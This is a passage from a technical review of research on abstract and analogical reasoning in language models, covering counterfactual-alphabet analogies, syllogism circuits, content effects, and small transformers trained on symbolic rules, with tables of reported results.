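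With code, GPT-4 got 50 of 120 problems wrong, an accuracy of 58%, which did not differ significantly from the human participants' accuracy. In 23 of the 50 errors, its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Results were nearly the same with a second shuffled alphabet that Hodel and West had not published, so GPT-4 could not have learned these problems from their data.

The journal version by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) added several controls. GPT-4 without code got 21.7% of the problems right. The version with code got 22.5% when the researchers told it not to use code, so its improvement with code came from running the code and not from other differences between the two versions. Written reasoning helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. When the researchers asked it how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, with true distances from −2 to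 2, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

These controls show convincingly that GPT-4 had trouble reading distances from a list. They less clearly support Webb and colleagues' claim that this trouble is separate from analogical reasoning. In the example, m comes two places after v. A model that cannot work out the distance between two letters cannot identify that relation, even if it can name the next letter when asked. This also explains how GPT-4 could pass Lewis and Mitchell's check, which gives the relation and asks for a letter, and still fail the analogies, where the model has to find the relation from the letters.

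Using code also removes the conflict the test was meant to create. After GPT-4 converts the letters to 15 and 17, it is working with ordinary numbers, and knowing the usual alphabet no longer leads it towards a different answer. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, and point out that people solve problems this way too. That is a fair defence of GPT-4's problem-solving, but we can learn little from the results with code about whether a mechanism inside the model can apply a relation despite a competing association.

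Later results count against a purely numerical explanation. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave five simple problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged 7 to 9, and four language models. The problems used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of keyboard symbols beginning "* @ % !". The table gives average accuracy.

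| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Claude 3.5 named the letters one or two places before and after a given letter about equally well in all three alphabets, but its accuracy on the analogies was 22 points lower with symbols than with the Latin alphabet. Llama-3.1 405B had trouble with symbols on both tasks, so difficulty finding positions may fully explain its trouble with the symbol analogies.

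The Greek alphabet in this study was in its normal order, and the symbols had no well-known order to contradict, except perhaps their order on a keyboard. Accuracy fell even though there was little conflict, which suggests that unfamiliarity also caused part of the decline in permuted alphabets. To separate the effects of unfamiliarity and conflict, researchers would have to count the wrong answers that follow the ordinary alphabet, like "m" in the first example. Lewis and Mitchell sorted errors into four types, but none isolates these answers. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult test problems, gives clearer evidence that a new order competes with the familiar one. Some models that had to sort words in a new alphabetical order interpreted that order correctly but still sorted the words by the English one.

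In a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) also varied digit matrices, three-by-three grids with a missing entry. They either replaced the digits with other symbols or moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place.

| Solver | Original | Symbols instead of digits | Gap moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 77% |
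| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 79% | 48% |

Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference here, although the symbol version left out problems in which the digits increase or decrease, since symbols have no order. The models failed when the gap moved, even though GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine versions of a simple test grid. The explanation by Webb and colleagues does not cover this failure, because the task does not involve counting through an alphabet. A test of content independence would also miss it, because renaming the fillers does not move the gap.

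The models in these analogy studies all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The problem of interpretation is still the same for any model that fails.

### Flipped labels and false facts

An earlier form of conflict test reverses the labels in a classification task. The examples label good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", and a model that follows them must also reverse the label for a new review. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that small models mostly kept the usual meanings of the labels, while larger ones could follow the reversed examples. They also replaced the labels with unrelated words, much as Pan and colleagues did with abstract symbols, and larger models again did better. The reversed-label test shows that a model can set aside a label's usual meaning but, like the test with abstract symbols, it does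 not require a new relation.

Other researchers have studied what happens inside a model when a false statement in the prompt conflicts with a stored fact. In 2023, Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick used prompts that gave a country the wrong capital and then asked for its capital. They identified some attention heads that made the remembered city a more likely answer and others that did the same for the city in the prompt. In 2024, Francesco Ortu and colleagues traced a similar competition using false sentences, such as one attributing the iPhone to Google. Both groups shifted the balance between the two answers by strengthening or weakening a few heads.

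These experiments locate a competition between recall and copying. A model that repeats a false capital from the prompt has not necessarily applied the relation "is the capital of", since copying the only other city in the text would give the same answer. The prompt about Japan's capital moving to Osaka has this weakness. A better prompt would mention two new cities. It could state that Japan has moved its capital to Osaka and its main port to Kobe, and then continue "France is to Paris as Japan is to". The answer "Tokyo" would indicate recall, while "Osaka" would indicate that the model applied the relation. A model that just copies a city from the prompt would answer "Kobe" some of the time, particularly if half the prompts gave the port first.

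When a rule contradicts what a model knows, the model may still represent the answer it doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues could often read the true answer from GPT-J's activations when the model repeated a falsehood. The answer implied by a rule might likewise be readable when the model answers from what it knows.

### Symbols with misleading meanings

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, created a conflict between a calculation and the ordinary meaning of the symbols in it. Each prompt contained a table that assigned a new symbol to each digit, the plus sign and the equals sign, followed by an addition in those symbols. In one prompt, the sum 34825 + 6071 = becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", where "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4, "France" for the plus sign, the comma for 6 and "word" for the equals sign. The correct response is 40896,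 or the same number in the new symbols, whereas a model that answers "Paris" has responded to the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers tested the same five additions at five levels of meaning and ran each prompt ten times. The table shows the share of all responses that gave the correct sum. Two of the models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1, are reasoning models, which are trained to generate a long series of steps before the final answer.

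| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

Only the reasoning models ever answered the embedded question, and they did so rarely. At the last level, r1 answered it in 10% of its responses and o1 in 6%. GPT-4o always attempted the sum but got it wrong more than half the time. De Leeuw and colleagues call this a hidden effect, because meaning interferes with the calculation even after the model has identified the task as a calculation. They conclude that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning.

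The decline with meaningful symbols is a clear content effect, since the arithmetic was the same at every level. But the conclusion is too strong, because o1 made almost no errors on the same test and v3 was right at least 88% of the time. The published figures for GPT-4o and r1 are also identical at four of the five levels. That would be a strange coincidence for two models, so the figures are worth checking against the raw data.

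Another problem with the last level, which De Leeuw and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that some of its sentences include the phrase "answer in one word". A model might treat this as an instruction, write out fewer steps, and so make more mistakes in translating the symbols. It would then have failed to ignore the meaning of the words, but this would not show that associations with France disrupted the addition. GPT-4o's errors cannot settle the question, because a wrong sum does not show what interfered with the calculation, whereas the answer "Paris" would. An experimenter could use sentences with no instruction about length, and patch activations from a prompt with meaningless symbols to find the step at which the calculation goes wrong.

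### Syllogisms and belief

Syllogisms make the conflict more precise, because their validity depends only on their form. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the circuit that completes arguments of this kind in GPT-2 Medium:

| Content | Premises | Completion of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | All A are B. All B are C. | Therefore, all A are C. |
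| True premises | All men are humans. All humans are mortal. | Therefore, all men are mortal. |
| False premises | All pilots are people. All people are blond. | Therefore, all pilots are blond. |

The model sees everything except the last word. Kim and colleagues counted it as correct if it preferred the new term, C, to the middle term, B, which links the premises:

δ = logit(C) − logit(B) > 0.

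They first found the circuit using letters alone. One kind of patching experiment changed the second B, so that the premises became "All A are B. All D are C." The premises then have no link, and the preferred completion changes from C to B. Another replaced all the letters, to find heads that carry the terms themselves to the end of the prompt. The results suggested three stages:

1. Early layers favour B, because "all A are" repeats the beginning of the first premise and B came next there.
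2. Induction heads detect that B occurs twice. Head 10 in layer 11 attends to the second B and lowers its score.
3. Other heads, called mover heads, carry information about the terms to the last position. With B suppressed, the model answers C.

In this circuit, the model first favours a copied answer and then suppresses it, which resembles a small-scale override. Kim and colleagues found that the circuit was necessary and sufficient for every unconditionally valid form of syllogism on which the model was at least 60% accurate. When they replaced the letters with real words, the circuit was still necessary, but additional heads that carry world knowledge also affected the answer. They describe these heads as contaminating the circuit. They found similar patterns of suppression in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, though attention heads contributed in more complicated ways in larger models.

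Kim and colleagues conclude that models learn content-independent mechanisms that transfer between kinds of syllogism, but that these mechanisms aren't abstract logical primitives, because world knowledge can affect them. A simpler reason to doubt that the circuit represents logic is that it could work by suppressing a repeated term and producing the one that remains, regardless of how the premises relate the terms. An example that would expose this is "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". B is again the repeated term, but here it is also the correct completion, because the first premise states that all A are B. A circuit that merely suppresses repeated terms would produce C, which does not follow from the premises. It would make the same mistake with any choice of letters, so it would still be independent of content.

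World knowledge could also affect how the model represents validity itself. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examines how models represent the two properties and attributes the confusion to an overlap between their representations. As an example with invented numbers, suppose activations have two dimensions and the model judges an argument valid if the first coordinate is positive. A valid argument with neutral content has the activation (1, 0), and an implausible conclusion adds −2 times the direction for plausibility. If that direction's first coordinate is greater than 0.5, the resulting activation has a negative first coordinate, and the model judges the valid argument invalid.

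| Direction for plausibility | Activation for a valid but implausible argument | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), at right angles to validity | (1, −2) | Valid |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly aligned with validity | (−0.2, −1.6) | Invalid |

When the plausibility and validity directions overlap, implausibility directly changes the quantity the model uses to judge validity, so no separate mechanism is needed to override logic. A probe trained only on plausible valid arguments and implausible invalid ones could not reveal this overlap, since either property would predict the label. The experimenter needs all four combinations of plausibility and validity, and should then move activations along the plausibility direction to see whether judgements of validity change.

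Some systems avoid the problem by leaving the judgement to other software. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates each sentence into formal logic and a theorem prover decides whether the argument is valid. The prover's result does not depend on whether the sentences are true in the real world, though their content could still affect the translation. As with GPT-4's use of code, success shows what the whole system can do, but not how the model would judge the argument alone.

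### Whether content independence is necessary

People often fail to show relational abstraction if it requires behaviour that is completely independent of content. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known demonstration in the 1960s. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must choose the cards that could show the rule to be false, which are A and 7. Most people choose wrongly, often picking A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. Many more people succeed when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18 and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, even though the logical form is the same.

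*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares people and models on this task and two others. On simple inferences between sentences, both were accurate and content made little difference. On syllogisms, both were less accurate and did significantly better when the content supported the logical answer. On Wason's task, the models were generally more accurate than people but also showed larger content effects.

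Defenders of abstraction in language models can therefore argue that human reasoning is only partly abstract, and that it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) supports this argument. It compares people with 46 open-weight models on everyday problems about cause and effect, and finds that both make similar mistakes when a one-word change alters the correct answer. The mistakes are also very consistent across models.

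This argument shows that content effects are compatible with whatever ability people have, but not that models have the same ability. Models learn from human writing, so they could reproduce human errors without sharing the process behind them. Also, if people solve everyday problems by matching patterns, the right conclusion may be that neither people nor models reason abstractly about them, and the standard for abstract reasoning can stay the same.

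People and models do not always fail in the same way. In the study by Stevenson and colleagues, adults and children handled unfamiliar symbols about as well as letters, while all four models did worse with the symbols. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and a third colleague gave nine models and 100 people genuine riddles and questions that have the form of a riddle but a literal answer. To use a made-up pair, "What has hands but can't clap?" calls for an inventive answer (a clock), while "What has hands and can clap?" does not. The models did better on the genuine riddles, and the people did better on the literal questions. The researchers suggest that the models may have remembered the riddles.

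A separate defence is that an abstract mechanism may exist but lose to a competing one. This can be made exact for a choice between two answers. Let r be how strongly the rule favours the correct answer and c how strongly the content does, with c negative when the content favours the wrong one. If the two add up, as contributions to a logit do, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r + c)).

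Here are the results for a model whose rule mechanism has a strength of 2 and a model with no such mechanism:

| Content | With the mechanism (r = 2) | Without it (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the rule (c = 2) | 98% | 88% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 88% | 50% |
| Contradicts the rule (c = −2) | 50% | 12% |

Both models show a large content effect, although r is the same for all content within each model. A content effect in behaviour therefore does not prove that the mechanism depends on content. The models differ most clearly on neutral material, where only the model with the mechanism performs above chance. This is a good reason to use arbitrary tokens alongside counterfactual content, as Kim and colleagues did with letters.

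This defence can explain away any failure, because someone can always claim that a model that gave the ordinary answer had the rule but something stronger prevailed. The claim needs evidence other than the failed answers. Success on neutral material provides only part of that evidence, because the model may use a mechanism for letters that doesn't operate when the prompt contains words. The finding that the syllogism circuit remains necessary for real words is more useful, because it shows that the mechanism still contributes when content interferes.

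The criterion can also be a matter of degree. The traces of token identity in symbolic heads suggest that few mechanisms would pass an absolute test, and Wessel's ratio is one way to measure how much of a mechanism's effect survives a change of fillers. But because the ratio is an average, a value of 0.5 could come from a mechanism that works at half strength for every filler, or from one that works fully for half of them and not at all for the rest. The second is much closer to a collection of special cases, so researchers should report how the effect varies between kinds of content as well as its average.

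These arguments make it unreasonable to require that a model's answers never depend on content, but the mechanism still needs some content independence. If r disappeared whenever the fillers changed, there would be no common relation for the mechanism to represent. How much r can vary before this happens is partly a matter of definition, so the strength of the effect is more informative than a pass or fail verdict.

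### An overridden mechanism and an absent one

To establish that a rule lost the competition, researchers have to examine the prompts on which the model failed. Averages that include successful prompts could show a code for the rule that was present only when the model succeeded. In the swapped alphabet, the relevant prompts are the ones to which the model answered "m" instead of "e". The model's activations could then show one of several things:

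| State of the rule | Its code on failed prompts | Effect of moving the code to a neutral prompt | Effect of weakening the stored association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | About as strong as on successful prompts | The model applies the rule | The answer changes to "e" |
| Too weak | Present but fainter | Little effect unless the researcher amplifies it | "e" becomes more likely but may not come first |
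| Mixed with world knowledge | Shifted by the content | The model applies the rule but also carries over a bias | Depends on whether the two can be separated |
| Absent | No code beyond chance | No effect | The model guesses, or gives another familiar answer |

A neutral prompt in this test would use symbols with no usual order and leave out the worked example, so that the rule could come only from the patch. If patching in an activation from a failed prompt makes the model replace the last symbol with the next one in the list, the failed run must have contained the rule in a usable form, which a probe alone could not show.

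Weakening the stored association needs more care. If a task has only two plausible answers, suppressing one will usually produce the other, whether or not the model has the rule. The syllogism test has this weakness, since lowering B leaves C as the obvious alternative. Letter strings are better because there are 26 candidates. The researcher should also apply the same intervention to problems with a different rule, such as moving the last letter back one place. If the model has both rules, [i j k l] should become [i j k e] under one and [i j k k] under the other.

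Results from prompts without a conflict suggest that some failures come from a weak signal rather than a missing circuit. Wessel tested small models on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. When the rule moved the first letter back one place, Gemma 2-2B gave the right first letter only 23.6% of the time after two examples, but it always gave the right third letter, which does not change. The model therefore had trouble changing the first letter, not copying the third. In the ABA task, more examples mostly strengthened the same heads. If this also held for letter strings, a low score after two examples would reflect a weak signal.

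When Llama-3.1 70B answered the ABA task incorrectly, the outputs of its symbolic induction heads still grouped by role, though less clearly than when it answered correctly. This suggests that the code for role was weakened rather than absent. But the fragments in that task have no familiar answer that could override the rule, so researchers still need to make the same comparison on prompts where a strong association favours a particular wrong answer.

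The result may also depend on which part of the model the researcher examines. When GPT-J repeated a falsehood, it had apparently often recalled the truth but still output the falsehood. But in Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's experiments, the step that converts a country into its capital seems not to have run at all when the prompt supplied the answer. Similarly, a model's middle layers might identify the relation "next letter" from an example, but the model might never apply it to the alphabet in the prompt. The model would then represent the relation but lack the procedure for using it, and an experimenter who patched only one of the two steps would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

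## Models trained from scratch on known data

Nobody can list everything in a large pretrained model's training data, so researchers can never be certain whether a filler, a pair or a relation is new to it. They can avoid this by training a small model from scratch on data they generate themselves. They then know exactly which tokens appeared in training, in which roles and in which combinations. They can also train copies that differ in only one respect, such as the number of tokens, to find out what causes a mechanism to develop. Merullo, Smith and colleagues could report only a correlation with frequency, because they did not alter the training data.

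For example, suppose each prompt has one complete ABA or ABB line and the first two items of another, with four different tokens in all. A vocabulary of 50 tokens gives about 11 million possible prompts, so a training set of 2 million covers 18% of them. A vocabulary of 100 tokens gives about 188 million, and a training set of the same size covers 1%. The researcher can check whether any test prompt was in the training data.

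Al-Saeedi and Harma (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, trained models on sequences that followed abstract templates and found that two layers were enough to learn a template.

### The role swap and the flip rate

Li and Webb trained transformers with the design of GPT-2 Small on the ABA and ABB rules. In terms of the earlier fragments, one of their prompts would be "iac ilege iac ks ixe", and the answer would be "ks". The trained models had symbol abstraction heads in their first layer. To measure whether a code for the role affects the answer, Li and Webb used a role swap:

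1. Run the model on 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, and record the residual stream at the third token after every layer.
2. Average the recordings for each rule. This removes most of the information about particular tokens and leaves a vector e(A) for role A and e(B) for role B.
3. On a new ABA prompt, replace the activation z at the third token with z − e(A) + e(B), in every layer at once. On an ABB prompt, do the opposite.
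4. Count the prompt as flipped if the model now gives the answer that the other rule requires, such as "ixe" instead of "ks".

The flip rate is the number of flipped prompts divided by the number tested. A high flip rate satisfies the causal condition for content independence, because it means that a code averaged over many fillers makes the model apply the other rule to the fillers in the current prompt. A low flip rate is harder to interpret. The model may have a separate code for each token, or it may compare the items at a position other than the third token, where this intervention would not detect the comparison.

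| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different prompts, 10,000 tokens, two rules | Near 0% |
| At least 100,000 different prompts, 10,000 tokens, two rules | 100% |
| 50 tokens, two rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, two rules | 5% |
| At least 500 tokens, two rules | Near 100% |
| 100 tokens, ten rules | 95% |

The result for 200 prompts is unsurprising, since those models memorised their training data and failed on new prompts. The models with small vocabularies are more interesting because they answered new prompts correctly. The comparison between two rules and ten does not isolate the effect of the number of rules, because the ten rules are five-item patterns such as ABABA and ABCCC, which also made the examples longer.

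Li and Webb took these measurements when each model first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained the models with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens for much longer, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, so a small vocabulary delayed the role code but did not prevent it. This resembles grokking, in which a network first fits its data with one solution and much later develops a more general one.

The delay also depended on model size. With 50 tokens, a tiny two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, compared with 0% for the standard twelve-layer one. Li and Webb suggest that the tiny model was too small to learn the statistical shortcut that the larger one used at first.

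### High accuracy without a role code

In another experiment, Li and Webb varied what they call role-token bias, the share of the vocabulary that fills only one role during training. At 100% bias, half the tokens appear only in role A and the other half only in role B. A model can then work out the rule from which token comes third, without comparing it with the first two.

Accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum at every level of bias, but the flip rate fell from 98% with no bias to almost 0% with full bias. Models with nearly the same accuracy therefore worked in different ways. Accuracy could not reveal this because the ordinary test prompts linked tokens to roles in the same way as the training prompts, so a model that relied on those links would still answer correctly.

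To expose such models, Li and Webb also swapped the roles of the two groups of tokens at test time. Suppose "iac" and "ks" appeared only in role A during training, and "ilege" and "ixe" only in role B. Three strategies then give these answers:

| Strategy | Ordinary prompt, "iac ilege iac ks ixe" | Reversed prompt, "ilege iac ilege ixe ks" |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the items and apply the rule | "ks" | "ixe" |
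| Copy the fourth item if the third is an A-only token, and the fifth if it is a B-only token | "ks" | "ks", which is wrong |
| Choose whichever of the last two items belongs to the same group as the third | "ks" | "ixe" |

With 100 tokens and full bias, the models failed on reversed prompts. With a larger vocabulary, they succeeded at every level of bias, even when no token had changed roles in training. This success is weaker evidence of abstraction than it appears, because the last strategy in the table also passes the reversed test without comparing any items in the example. A stricter test would use tokens from one group in both roles. In "iac dal iac ks mor", where every token was A-only in training, a model could not use group membership to choose between "ks" and "mor".

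Reversed-role accuracy and flip rate therefore need not agree. In the training curves that Li and Webb give for 100 tokens, both fell as bias increased. But with no bias there are no groups to swap, so the reversed test is the same as the ordinary one. The plain model with 100 tokens passed that test when its flip rate was only 5%. Li and Webb do not state the vocabulary size for their main bias result. If it was 100, as in the training curves, the 98% probably comes from later in training than the 5%, although the bias experiments also used 5 million training prompts instead of 2 million.

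Models trained with a large vocabulary can still be biased. Li and Webb also trained models to bind attributes to entities, using prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". They then swapped the code that marks which pair the question is about. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, the flip rate was 100% when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but 44% when each token had a fixed role.

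### Networks without attention

Li and Webb compared architectures using 10,000 tokens. A plain multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers with no attention, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Three modified transformers, each without a feature that might help with symbolic computation, reached about 90% to 100%. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms and that the transformer's architecture is unnecessary, though the standard transformer learned the task in about half as many steps as the MLP.

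The MLP result is good evidence that a network without attention heads can have a code for the rule that works across tokens, but it is less specific than the transformer result. An MLP has no separate residual stream for the third token, so Li and Webb added the vector to the network's whole hidden state in every block. The vector could therefore have changed the choice between the last two items directly, without changing the role assigned to the third. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the MLP implements the mechanism.

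Even Li and Webb's transformers lacked the symbolic induction and retrieval heads found in Llama-3.1 70B. To find out how these models applied the rule instead, they trained a classifier on the residual stream at the last position for one rule and tested it on the other. In layers 0 to 4, the classifier identified which token had role A under either rule. From layer 7 on, it identified which token was the correct answer.

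In a simplified picture, the model stores the role A token in one slot and the role B token in another, and always outputs the contents of the second slot. It swaps the contents for ABA but not for ABB. Li and Webb describe the real operation as a rotation of the residual stream. It works for any pair of tokens, so content independence does not require the three kinds of head found in pretrained models. They suggest that the missing heads may develop only when training includes more rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. In the ABA task, a single example is always enough to identify the rule.

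### Symbols that never appeared in training

Li and Webb took their test tokens from the training vocabulary, so the tokens were arbitrary but not novel. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) trained models with one set of symbols and tested them with another. For example, a model might learn to label AA and BB as +1 and AB as −1, and then have to label CC and CD.

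They proved that a classical MLP cannot do this. It has separate input weights for each symbol at each position, and the weights for C and D keep their random starting values throughout training. The network's output, averaged over many random starts, is therefore the same for CC as for CD. Since the correct labels are +1 and −1, the average squared error on at least one of the two pairs is 1 or more, however much training data there is. Marcus's copying network failed for a similar reason.

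This does not contradict Li and Webb's result. They tested their MLP only on tokens from its training vocabulary. The MLP also used the same embedding for a token at every position, so a repeated token produced a repeated pattern in the input, and the proof does not cover that design.

For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a positive result. They analysed a very wide model with one layer, in which only the final output weights are trained. On an unseen string, the difference between its output and the correct label is at most

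C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a chosen probability of failure, and c and C are constants that depend on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the probability that the most common symbol appears in an example of a given template. If a template uses two symbols drawn evenly from 1,000, each symbol appears in 0.2% of examples, so ρ is 500. Using four times as many symbols halves the second term, but adding examples with the same symbols leaves it unchanged. This agrees with Li and Webb's finding that vocabulary size matters, although the theorem does not say how many symbols a real model needs.

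Transformers can succeed because attention can compare positions. Write 1 where the items at two positions are the same and 0 where they differ:

| | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 compared with items 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Item 2 compared with items 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Item 3 compared with items 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

These values differ between the rules but stay the same whichever symbols are used. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added one trainable number to each attention head to make such comparisons easier, and on several tasks the model then needed about a tenth as much data. Pretraining may have a similar effect. On a test that required telling ABA from ABB, a pretrained GPT-2 did better than the same network with random starting weights, and some of the pretrained model's heads already matched tokens strongly with themselves.

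Producing an unseen symbol is harder than labelling a string that contains one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, at the start of training, a simple attention-only model with large embeddings makes no progress on copying unseen symbols. Training changes how the model handles the directions of the embeddings in its data, but a new random embedding is nearly perpendicular to all of them. The proof covers only the start of training, but in experiments copying got worse as the embeddings grew. Adding one trainable number per head, which lets the head pass a token through unchanged, fixed the problem.

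### An ability that fades during training

A model can handle novel tokens early in training and later lose the ability. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Dual Process Learning* by replacing the embeddings of some tokens with random vectors. They call in-context learning structural if it still works with the random vectors, and conditional if it works with ordinary embeddings.

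They first studied MultiBERTs, a set of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They trained probes to distinguish nouns from adjectives, then tested them on sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random vectors in place of "dog" and "happy", so the probes could identify the noun only from the rest of the sentence. The probes' accuracy rose early in training and later fell to chance. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", later checkpoints increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective despite its position. Like Li and Webb's biased models, these checkpoints identified a word's role from the word itself.

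In a simplified version of this task, Anand and colleagues varied the share of words that could be either a noun or an adjective. When 1% of words were ambiguous in this way, the model memorised the class of almost all the others. When 50% were, it used context even for words with only one class. Structural learning faded in both cases, while conditional learning often persisted. A model can therefore still do well on arbitrary tokens after losing the ability to handle novel ones.

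The same fading occurred in Pythia-1.4B, a model trained on ordinary text. The model had to choose between Z and Y after "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", the same test Kim and colleagues used. When all three terms were letters, accuracy approached 100% during training, but when X alone was a random embedding, accuracy rose early and then dropped below 50%. Trouble producing the novel token cannot explain this failure, because the model never had to output it.

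Anand and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 Large for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text. In each step, they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings, and afterwards they restored the original ones.

| GPT-2 Large | Letters for all terms | Random embedding for X |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 93.3% | 2% |
| After fine-tuning | 92.3% | 92.7% |

Fine-tuning on the same kind of text without random embeddings left accuracy on the novel term well below chance. The successful fine-tuning used ordinary text rather than syllogisms, so it probably did not teach the model a new rule of inference. More likely, GPT-2 already had a suitable mechanism that unfamiliar embeddings disrupted. If so, failure on novel tokens is poor evidence that a model lacks the relation, though it does show that the mechanism depends on familiar embeddings for its fillers.

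Anand and colleagues also preserved the ability in a model trained from scratch by resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps, but the model could then no longer store information about particular words. When they stopped the resets partway through training, the model learned to use memory for common words and context for rare or novel ones.

### Letters that change their meaning

Resetting embeddings prevents a model from relying on what a token meant earlier in training. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) achieved something similar by changing the meaning of every token in every sequence. Its small transformers learned from up to 200 facts about groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set, such as the numbers 0 to 3 with addition that wraps round after 3.

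In an invented example, k, m, r and t stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, so "mr=t" means 1 + 2 = 3. The next sequence would assign the letters differently, so the model could not memorise that m and r give t.

The trained model was nearly perfect even when neither the queried fact nor its reversed form appeared in the sequence. It also solved groups with eight elements that were not in its training data. Todd and colleagues identified three strategies besides copying a fact that had already appeared:

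- In commutative copying, the model finds "rm=t" and gives the same answer for "mr=". One attention head does most of this work.
- In identity recognition, "kt=t" shows that k leaves other elements unchanged, so "kr=" must be r. One head promotes both letters in the question, and another suppresses the identity element, k.
- In closure-based cancellation, the model starts with every letter known to belong to the group and eliminates those that cannot be right. If "mk=m", "mm=r" and "mt=k" have appeared, then "mr=" must be t, because combining m with different elements always gives different results.

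The researchers tested these strategies causally. For cancellation, they found one part of the activation that encodes the possible answers and another that encodes the eliminated ones. Copying the first part from one sequence into another produced the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. They had trained the method to find a part with this effect, so the result shows that the information can be separated, but does not show that the model normally uses exactly this part.

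All three strategies work for any assignment of letters, so they are largely content-independent, but none requires the model to work out the group's operation in general. The commutative copying head followed its rule even in groups where the order of the elements matters, and so promoted wrong answers. The model solved only about 60% of associative problems, where it had to chain several facts together, compared with at least 97% of the problems designed for each of the other strategies. A model can therefore succeed with freely changing symbols by using a collection of useful rules instead of one representation of the relation.

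### Analogy between two invented worlds

The tasks so far involve relations within one sequence. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to find correspondences between two sets of entities, much as the sun corresponds to the nucleus of an atom. Both sets had the same pattern of relations, so if relation 12 linked two entities in one set, it also linked their counterparts in the other. The training data gave most of the correspondences directly, marked by a special token f, and the researchers tested the models on the rest.

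The models first learned the training facts, then learned to combine two relations, and only later found the missing correspondences. This last ability did not develop with only 100 kinds of relation, and in some runs with more kinds it appeared and then disappeared. Larger models were not consistently better, although adjusting the learning rate restored good performance in deeper ones.

Minegishi and colleagues propose a mechanism with two parts. During training, the embeddings of the two sets settle into similar arrangements. The model then finds an entity's counterpart by adding the vector for f:

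e(target) ≈ e(source) + f.

The token f attends to the source entity and copies information about it, which the residual stream adds to f's own representation. In support of this, the researchers found that the direction from source to target aligned more closely with f as performance improved. However, they acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational.

The vector f is the same for every entity, so in one sense the mechanism is independent of the filler. But it depends on where training placed each entity, as does the vector that leads from countries to capitals. A new entity with a random embedding would not be in a suitable position, even if the prompt described all its relations.

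The design of the task may also have made alignment easy. In the standard version, each set had ten entities, and the researchers chose the labels for the 90 ordered pairs at random from 10,000 relations. Most labels therefore linked only one pair in each set, and an entity and its counterpart occurred with almost the same labels. A model could have aligned them by learning which tokens share contexts, without representing the relations any further. One correspondence in ten was held out, so the missing answer was also the only entity in the second set that had not yet been paired. The failure with 100 relations suggests that the models did not simply use elimination, which would have worked just as well with fewer relations.

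Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using prompts that defined two small sets of entities. In later layers, corresponding entities moved closer together as the correct answer became more probable. This result resembles the word grids of Park and colleagues and has the same weakness, since mixing nearby tokens could produce it.

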